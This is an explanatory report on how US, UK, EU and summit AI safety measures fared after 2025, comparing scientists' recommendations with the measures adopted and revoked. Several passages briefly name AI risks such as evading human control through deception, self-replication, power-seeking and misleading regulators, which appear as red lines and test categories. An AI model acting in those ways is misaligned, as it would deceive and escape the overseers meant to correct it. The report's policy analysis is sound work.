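# The 2025 rollback of AI safety measures that scientists had recommended, and what survived it

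## What had scientists recommended, and what had governments adopted by January 2025?

In 2023 and 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several other governments adopted their first policies aimed at the dangers of the most capable AI systems. President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test models, and the EU passed the AI Act, which includes duties for the makers of the most powerful models. Much of this changed direction in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, the February summit in Paris turned from safety to investment and adoption, the American and British institutes took "safety" out of their names, and in November the European Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. Here, "rollback"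 means a government's decision to end, weaken, delay or withdraw a measure that it had adopted or formally proposed. These events may not all meet this definition.

Leading AI scientists had publicly called for many such measures, and for stricter ones that governments did not adopt. This section compares the scientists' recommendations with the measures in place on January 19, 2025, the day before Executive Order 14148 rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

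### The plan of Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors

The fullest statement of what researchers wanted is a short paper by 25 authors. They include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, along with legal scholars, social scientists and the late psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A preprint listing 24 of them, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), came out in October 2023. The journal Science published a longer revision, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), on May 20, 2024. Most of the governance proposals appear in both versions, but the revision is stricter in several places.

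"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that AI could outperform people across many critical domains within the current decade or the next, though the timing was uncertain, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. It therefore proposed strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A government can pass such a rule without first settling how fast AI will advance. The rules would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

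To run such a system, governments would need institutions with technical staff, the authority to act quickly and much more money. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the Science paper, compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is loose, since the FDA oversees whole industries that already exist, but it conveys the scale the scientists had in mind.

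The scientists also wanted governments to know far more about what developers were doing. They recommended that regulators require whistleblower protections, incident reporting, registration of key information on frontier systems and their data sets, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use.

Registration and monitoring need a test for which models to cover, and lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, which makes it convenient for a legal threshold. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that these algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.6 ×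 10^25 two years later, so a model with that capability would fall below a threshold fixed at 10^26. This is one reason to prefer capability milestones, if anyone can measure them reliably.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. The preprint called for regulators to get access for this purpose before deployment. The *Science* version went further and called for external auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, including access to the model's internals ("white-box" access) and the ability to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, which lets an auditor check whether a small amount of extra training would bring out a dangerous ability.

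Even with good access, testers can show that a model is able to, say, find and exploit software flaws, but they cannot reliably show that it is unable to. The same model may succeed in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. The paper also expressed doubt that governments could build up enough expertise quickly. To address these problems, the 2024 version added a proposal for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, with which a developer shows that a system's risks are acceptable. It identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards, models possible outcomes and makes claims that evidence could prove false. Makers of aircraft systems, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases.

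The most important feature of this proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under ordinary testing, a model goes ahead unless an evaluator finds a problem. With a safety case, the developer has to persuade the government, which sets the risk thresholds and employs experts to check the argument. Bengio and colleagues expected the idea to appeal even to people who doubt that AI will become very powerful, because a weak system is easy to show safe. But they also described rigorous risk assessment of frontier AI as an open problem, so a regulator that took the burden of proof seriously might have to refuse strong systems for some time, and a lenient one could end up accepting a safety case because it was well written.

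To back this up, the paper recommended holding developers and owners of frontier models legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they could not predict.

In 2024, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" urged governments to build the capacity to regulate exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could circumvent human control. It said governments should be ready to license development, halt development and deployment, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, and require information security that withstands state-level hackers. It did not ask governments to use these powers at that time.

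Until regulation was in place, Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific safety measure if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework at the end of 2024 illustrates the form. It graded models on several kinds of risk, and OpenAI promised to deploy only those rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and to develop further only those rated "high" or below, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bengio and colleagues wanted such commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, so that regulators could turn the best of them into standards for all companies.

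Finally, the scientists called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety.

### What the International Dialogues added

Several of the same people also took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the meeting's statement, which overlaps heavily with the preprint. Both include registration, monitoring of large data centres, independent audits and spending one-third of research budgets on safety. The statement's main addition is the idea of red lines that,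 if crossed, would require immediately terminating an AI system and all its copies. The signatories also wanted registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives, but they did not explain how a government would shut down copies of a model that anyone can download.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (Beijing, March 2024) names five red lines that an AI system should not cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly seeking power, substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, and consistently misleading designers or regulators about any of the other four. To enforce these, the signatories proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on whether its domestic rules met a shared standard, as judged by an international audit.

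IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, urged states to fund their AI safety institutes properly and to agree on emergency plans for severe incidents. It adopted the idea of a safety case, which developers would have to submit above early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. States could then require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. The statement also called for research into how one state could verify another's safety claims, for example through audits or mechanisms built into AI chips.

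### The position on January 19, 2025

Governments had by then adopted something that corresponded to most items on the list, though usually in a milder form.

In the United States, nearly every measure the government had adopted depended on Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations. The order used existing powers under the Defense Production Act, and a later president could revoke it by signing a new order.

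The EU had a statute, which is much harder to undo, but its relevant duties had not begun. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents from August 2, 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's text of *Article 52* requires developers to give notice within two weeks and the Commission to publish a list of the models. *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, and *Article 93* allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Legal protection against retaliation would not automatically cover whistleblowers who report AI Act infringements until a year later,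 on August 2, 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes.

The United Kingdom had an institute and no frontier AI law. Ministers had promised legislation but had not introduced a bill.

The summits produced political statements and voluntary pledges. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed that they had a role in the external testing of frontier models. The UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from leaving safety solely to companies. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects. That November, ten institutes and offices, including those of Kenya and Japan, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

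The table lists each recommendation beside its nearest counterpart. It leaves out bills by individual legislators, US state laws, and China. Bengio and colleagues listed China's 2023 rules on generative AI services among the early steps.

| Recommendation | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Summit process | Position on January 19, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, well-funded oversight institutions | AI Safety Institute, $10 million a year (agency body without its own statute) | AI Safety Institute (government body without statutory powers) | AI Office (statute) | Network of institutes (joint mission statement) | Adopted, without the funding |
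| Whistleblower protection | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | Whistleblower directive extended to the AI Act (statute, from August 2026) | None | Adopted in the EU, not yet applying |
| Incident reporting | None for frontier models | None | Serious incidents (statute, from August 2025) | None | Adopted in the EU, not yet applying |
| Registration of frontier models | Reports on models above 10^26 operations (executive order) | None | Notification and public list (statute, from August 2025) | None | Adopted in part |
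| Monitoring of supercomputers | Reports on large clusters (executive order) | None | None | None | Adopted in the US |
| Auditor access from the start of development | Testing before release (voluntary agreements) | Testing before release (voluntary) | Commission power to evaluate models (statute, not yet applying) | Governments' role in testing (political statement) | Adopted in weaker form |
| Safety cases, burden of proof on developers | None; companies report their own test results (executive order) | None | Duty to assess and reduce risks, without prior approval (statute, from August 2025) | None | Never adopted |
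| Liability for foreseeable harm | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | AI Liability Directive (proposed in 2022, not passed) | None | Proposed in the EU |
| Readiness to license development | None | None | None | None | Never adopted |
| Readiness to halt development and deployment | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market (statute, not yet applying) | Promise not to proceed if risks stay too high (voluntary pledge) | Adopted in part |
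| Security against state-level hackers | Reports on protection of model weights (executive order) | None | "Adequate" cybersecurity (statute, from August 2025) | Investment in protecting model weights (voluntary pledge) | Never adopted at that standard |
| If-then commitments | None in law | None in law | None in law | Company safety frameworks (voluntary pledge) | Adopted as a pledge |
| One-third of AI research budgets for safety | None | None | None | None | Never adopted |

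In four rows, governments had adopted nothing that could be rolled back: mandatory safety cases, licensing, security to the state-level standard, and the one-third share. The security row is the most arguable, because both the US order and the AI Act dealt with protecting models. But a duty to describe one's defences, or to keep them "adequate", is weaker than a duty to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The safety-case row is also arguable. The European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to evaluations before a model first goes on the market, with internal or independent external testing as appropriate. This moves the developer's own assessment earlier, but the developer still does not need anyone's consent to proceed.

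This report uses five labels for what had happened to each recommendation by December 2026. A recommendation is *kept* if the matching government measure still operates with about the same content and legal force, and *weakened* if the measure survives but covers less, is less binding or starts later. It is *replaced* if a government abolished the measure and introduced another with a similar purpose, and *ended* if nothing took the measure's place. It is *never adopted* if it had no real matching measure on January 19, 2025. If a government first adopted such a recommendation after that date, the report counts it as a gain, not a survival. A recommendation can have different labels in different places because the American, British and European measures had separate histories.

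### How much of this did the scientists bring about?

The scientists' list overlaps heavily with the governments' measures, but it came too late to have helped win the largest ones. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) was published as a preprint on October 24, 2023, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six days later, and an order that assigns detailed tasks across the federal government takes much longer than that to draft. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Anthropic had already made if-then commitments in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023.

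Some of the preprint's authors had already circulated its proposals, so they may have influenced the order earlier. The Science version cites a May 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, which Bengio co-wrote, and a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, which Gillian Hadfield co-wrote. Officials could have drawn on this work when they drafted the order. But the order and the preprint would also resemble each other if both drew on a common source, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that anyone in the White House listened to these particular scientists.

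The evidence is better for the United Kingdom. According to his disclosure in the Science paper, co-author David Krueger served in 2023 as a research director at the government's Foundation Model Taskforce. The organisers of the Ditchley meeting hoped to inform intergovernmental processes, and they released the statement on October 31, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. At that summit, the government commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as announced in its *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The commission gave Bengio, a leading author of the plan, a formal role in informing governments about the risks but no say in how they responded.

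Contact with officials continued in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories there, including UK government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account, from FAR AI, a nonprofit that had helped to organise the dialogues, does not mention any commitment in return. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lists the Ditchley and Beijing statements among its references. This is weaker evidence still, because it shows only that the agency's staff knew of the statements.

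The scientists' influence is hardest to judge at the Seoul summit. The *Science* paper appeared one day before the summit, when negotiators would have had their texts nearly finished, and the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) describes the release as coinciding with it. But the preprint had called for if-then commitments seven months earlier, and the Seoul pledge asked companies for much the same thing. The preprint may well have helped make one company's practice look like an expectation for all, though no document from the negotiations is available to confirm this. The independent scrutiny that the scientists had asked for came later and from outside government. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assesses twelve of the companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management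 in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Bengio and colleagues called the measures of 2023 and 2024 important initial steps that "fall critically short". They wrote that policy should do more than make companies report the results of "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations" shortly before deployment, citing Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act. Stuart Russell, a co-author, told the University of Oxford that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". On January 19, 2025, the only frontier AI duties binding on companies in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU were the reporting requirements of Executive Order 14110, which was revoked the next day.

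## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 end?

The duty to report on frontier models was one subsection of Executive Order 14110, which also covered civil rights, privacy, hiring and the government's own use of AI. In a little over a year, agencies had turned the order's instructions into surveys, memoranda, draft regulations and agreements with companies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but what happened to this work depended mostly on whether it had another legal basis.

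### How the reporting duty worked

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers to make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the department explained in the Federal Register (2024). BIS also runs export controls and regularly surveys industries that matter to defence.

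The order required Commerce to use this power on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. These tasks include helping non-experts to make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

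Nobody can check that definition before a model exists, so the order also set provisional thresholds in training compute, which are reproduced in a tracker by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could be dangerous. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This requirement covered clusters that could reach 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were in a single data centre, connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

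Model developers had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how they secured those weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and describe how they had responded. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

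This mainly gave the government information. In that interim period, companies had to submit the results of tests they had conducted, so a company that had not tested for self-replication had no results to submit on it. The subsection did not let Commerce stop a model whose results looked alarming.

### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

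Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training program needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

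6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 38 percent of Executive Order 14110's general threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to notify the European Commission about the model once the AI Act's duties applied. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens.

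The developer might still have had to report its hardware, because owners had to report clusters above the order's threshold whatever they trained on them. A cluster just above that threshold could finish this training run in about four and a half days at full theoretical capacity.

Whether a training run crosses the American threshold also depends on how the company counts operations. BIS later specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. A company that counted the pair as one would halve its total, and a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations would drop below the threshold. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, therefore asked BIS to adopt a shared counting method that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already proposed.

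### Did any company report, and did any model cross the line?

Accounts of the reporting requirement's first year seem to contradict each other. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (January 29, 2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. Stanford HAI rated the requirement "in progress", partly because Commerce had not revealed which companies had to comply. In September 2024, Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds for models and clusters.

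BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, on the legal-news site Mondaq, concluded that the White House had been referring to this survey. Three days after sending it, BIS can hardly have had many answers. By the autumn it had some. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Companies could do this without having finished a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the order also covered plans and hardware.

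Companies did report under the order. The Commerce Department had an interest in presenting the order as a success, but industry comments support its account. The Software & Information Industry Association gave detailed feedback on the survey's questions. It wanted them to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment and to better reflect the limited role of external evaluators. This suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security was asking about if-then commitments and outside testing, which the order's own list did not mention. The number of companies that answered, their names and their answers are not public because the Defense Production Act treats such information as confidential.

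Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Grok-3's main training run appears to have finished by January 2025, so xAI probably passed 10^26 operations while the order's reporting requirement still applied. It is not known whether xAI reported this to the Commerce Department.

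These are outside estimates. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI has to infer the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Under the order, the government could have asked the developer for the figure.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

The January 2024 survey collected information once, but the order called for it "on an ongoing basis", so on September 11, 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation to make reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing more to report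 would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The second change could have included clusters spread over several buildings. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

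Commerce took comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, until October 11, 2024. The rule's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalised that November, and a later tracking page still showed no matching final rule in February 2026. The proposal lapsed once the order behind it was revoked, though Commerce does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal.

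If the Commerce Department had finished the rule by the end of 2024, the first quarterly notices would have been due on January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation. A final rule would also have been harder to remove than an executive order. A new administration could have stopped enforcing it, but to repeal it, the administration would normally have had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that could hold up in court.

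The order also told Commerce to make American cloud companies report when foreign customers used their computers to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not made it final when the order was revoked. This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks dating from 2015, not on the Defense Production Act, as the order's text and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* show.

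### What happened after January 20, 2025

The revocation immediately ended the instruction to collect reports. It did not undo finished work, such as the survey answers already in Commerce's files or the risk assessments that nine agencies had completed for critical infrastructure. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, pointed out that Trump left Biden's January 2025 AI order on data centres and energy in place, perhaps because he wanted the industry to grow. Trump revoked that order in July.

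Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed three White House advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Until they could do so, they were to grant every available exemption. All of this had to be consistent with existing law, so the review could not override statutes. The order did not require the advisers to publish their findings, and it did not mention the reporting duty by name.

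Trump's January 2025 order on AI, Executive Order 14179, gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 on how federal agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. OMB published the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, in early April 2025. They put more weight on speed and adoption but kept much of the structure. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it and assess its effects, unless a senior official grants a waiver. They must also still publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) traces to M-25-21, an act of Congress and Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in his first term. These rules cover the government's own use of AI, so they matter little for the scientists' recommendations, which mostly concerned developers.

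Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Most of it concerned removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. It also recommended that CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that the government fund research on interpretability and control. It did not bring back mandatory reports, and as a list of recommendations to agencies, it had no legal force over companies. One of its proposals led the White House to ask the public that September to identify federal rules that hinder AI (Federal Register, 2025).

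### The AI Diffusion Rule

A control on model weights ended much later. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that Commerce issued in the last week of Biden's term, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not affect it. The rule also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. Most countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy, which could rise if data-centre providers met strict security standards and agreed to report on their operations, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none.

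The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the first time, above a compute threshold like the one in Biden's order. This was relevant to the scientists' concern about theft by foreign states, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. But an export licence covers deliberate transfers and does not require any protection against theft.

Companies were to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025. Earlier that month, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* recounts. This rescinded the rule in practice, and many accounts describe it that way, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during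 that time which parts were still valid.

In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft replacement for the Biden rule, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026). Commerce had just called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but the new draft also seemed quite burdensome to people familiar with it.

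On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the worldwide licensing system, which BIS said it had never enforced, and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule kept some provisions, including the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

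Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The new requirement partly serves the purpose of Biden's unfinished cloud proposal, because both deal with foreign developers who rent computing power instead of buying chips. It is stricter than the proposal because it requires a licence and not just a report, but it covers fewer countries and gives the government no information about training runs by American companies.

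The table shows what became of each measure.

| Measure | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing reports on frontier models and large clusters | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed regulation | Lapsed without a final version |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign training runs | Proposed regulation under emergency powers | Not final when the order fell |
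| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | OMB memoranda | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| Inventories of federal AI use | Act of Congress and a 2020 executive order | Continued |
| Export control on model weights | Export regulation | Unenforced from May 2025, removed in November 2026 |
| Testing of new models before release | Voluntary agreements with companies | Continued |
| Power to demand information from industry | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Continued |

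The last two rows show the limits of what the revocation achieved. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements under Biden, and in May 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. BIS still sends mandatory surveys under section 705. It could in principle survey AI developers again without a new law, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act.

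The main loss was the government's right to regular information about the most powerful models, just as companies began to build models large enough to be covered. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Nothing replaced the federal reporting requirement in 2025.

### Was revocation justified?

Executive Order 14179 gave only the general reason that the old policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". Critics of the reporting duty had more specific complaints, and the most practical one was the cost of compliance.

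Commerce estimated that quarterly reports would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. SIIA replied that, based on its members' experience, the reports would take considerably longer, and it worried about the effect on start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also thought Commerce had not justified quarterly reports.

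This is a weak argument for abolishing the duty. Even if the estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees, and Commerce described all the companies in scope as well-resourced. Both associations asked for less frequent reports, the Chamber once a year and SIIA once or twice a year. SIIA also said it supported the order's aim of balancing security and innovation. The burden could have grown as more companies passed 10^26 operations, but the order required Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date.

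The legal objection is more serious. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden had based the testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, although concerns about broad "societal harms", such as discrimination and job losses, drove the order. If a president can use that law to demand information from any industry whose products might be dangerous, its defence purpose no longer limits the power very much.

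Commerce answered that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on frontier models. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI. Commerce said the government therefore needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The Defense Production Act explicitly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security.

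This reasoning works well for questions about reliability and cybersecurity. It is weaker for a test of whether a model can copy itself, which mainly concerns the product's dangers and only indirectly concerns military supply. Still, the act gives the president wide discretion over what information is necessary, and Biden used it only to collect information. A court might well have accepted an occasional survey but examined a permanent reporting system more closely. No court ruled on this before Trump revoked the order.

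According to Axios, many Republicans and companies saw the use of the Defense Production Act as presidential overreach. On this view, Congress should impose any lasting duty on a major industry. Some supporters of the reports partly agreed. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the proposal because it would inform the government about the state and safety of American AI, but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled the doubts about the president's authority.

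That is a good argument for replacing the order with a law. It is a weaker argument for revoking the duty before Congress had acted, because the government lost the information in the meantime and Congress passed no substitute in 2025. Revocation also did not end presidential pressure on companies. Axios found that they still faced significant pressure to cooperate with the government under Trump's 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, even though the administration called its provisions voluntary.

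## What changed at the Paris AI Action Summit, and which earlier summit commitments outlasted it?

The summit promises of 2023 and 2024 had no legal force, so no president could revoke them as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. They could only lapse, as governments stopped repeating them or companies missed their deadlines or rewrote their pledges. Some did lapse at Paris or afterwards, while others continued with little support from the summits.

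### What governments and companies had promised

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. It singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop policies suited to their own laws, and support an international research network on frontier AI safety. They also expected to hold "future international AI Safety Summits".

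A smaller group backed the statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, without China, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some companies were falling behind on their testing commitments well before 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that, of four developers that had agreed to testing before release, three had not yet given the British institute pre-release access to their models.

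The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed, in a separate statement, to develop shared risk thresholds. These would define when a model's capabilities, such as helping to build biological or chemical weapons, would pose a severe risk without safeguards.

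The companies' pledge was the most detailed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which sixteen organisations signed. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

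This was an if-then commitment of the kind that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had asked for, but the companies chose their own thresholds and had to consult their home governments only "as appropriate". They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why. Nobody was assigned to check whether they kept the pledge, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. That brought the number of signatories to twenty.

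### What was different in Paris

The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and it dealt with a much wider range of subjects.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Main subjects | Risks of frontier models | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Public-interest AI, access, jobs, energy, investment and governance |
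| Governments' main text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence |
| Support for that text | 28 countries and the EU at the time | 10 countries and the EU for the declaration, 27 nations for the ministerial statement | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| United States and United Kingdom | Both joined | Both joined | Neither signed |
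| Severe risks from frontier models | The main concern | Plan for shared thresholds | Not mentioned |

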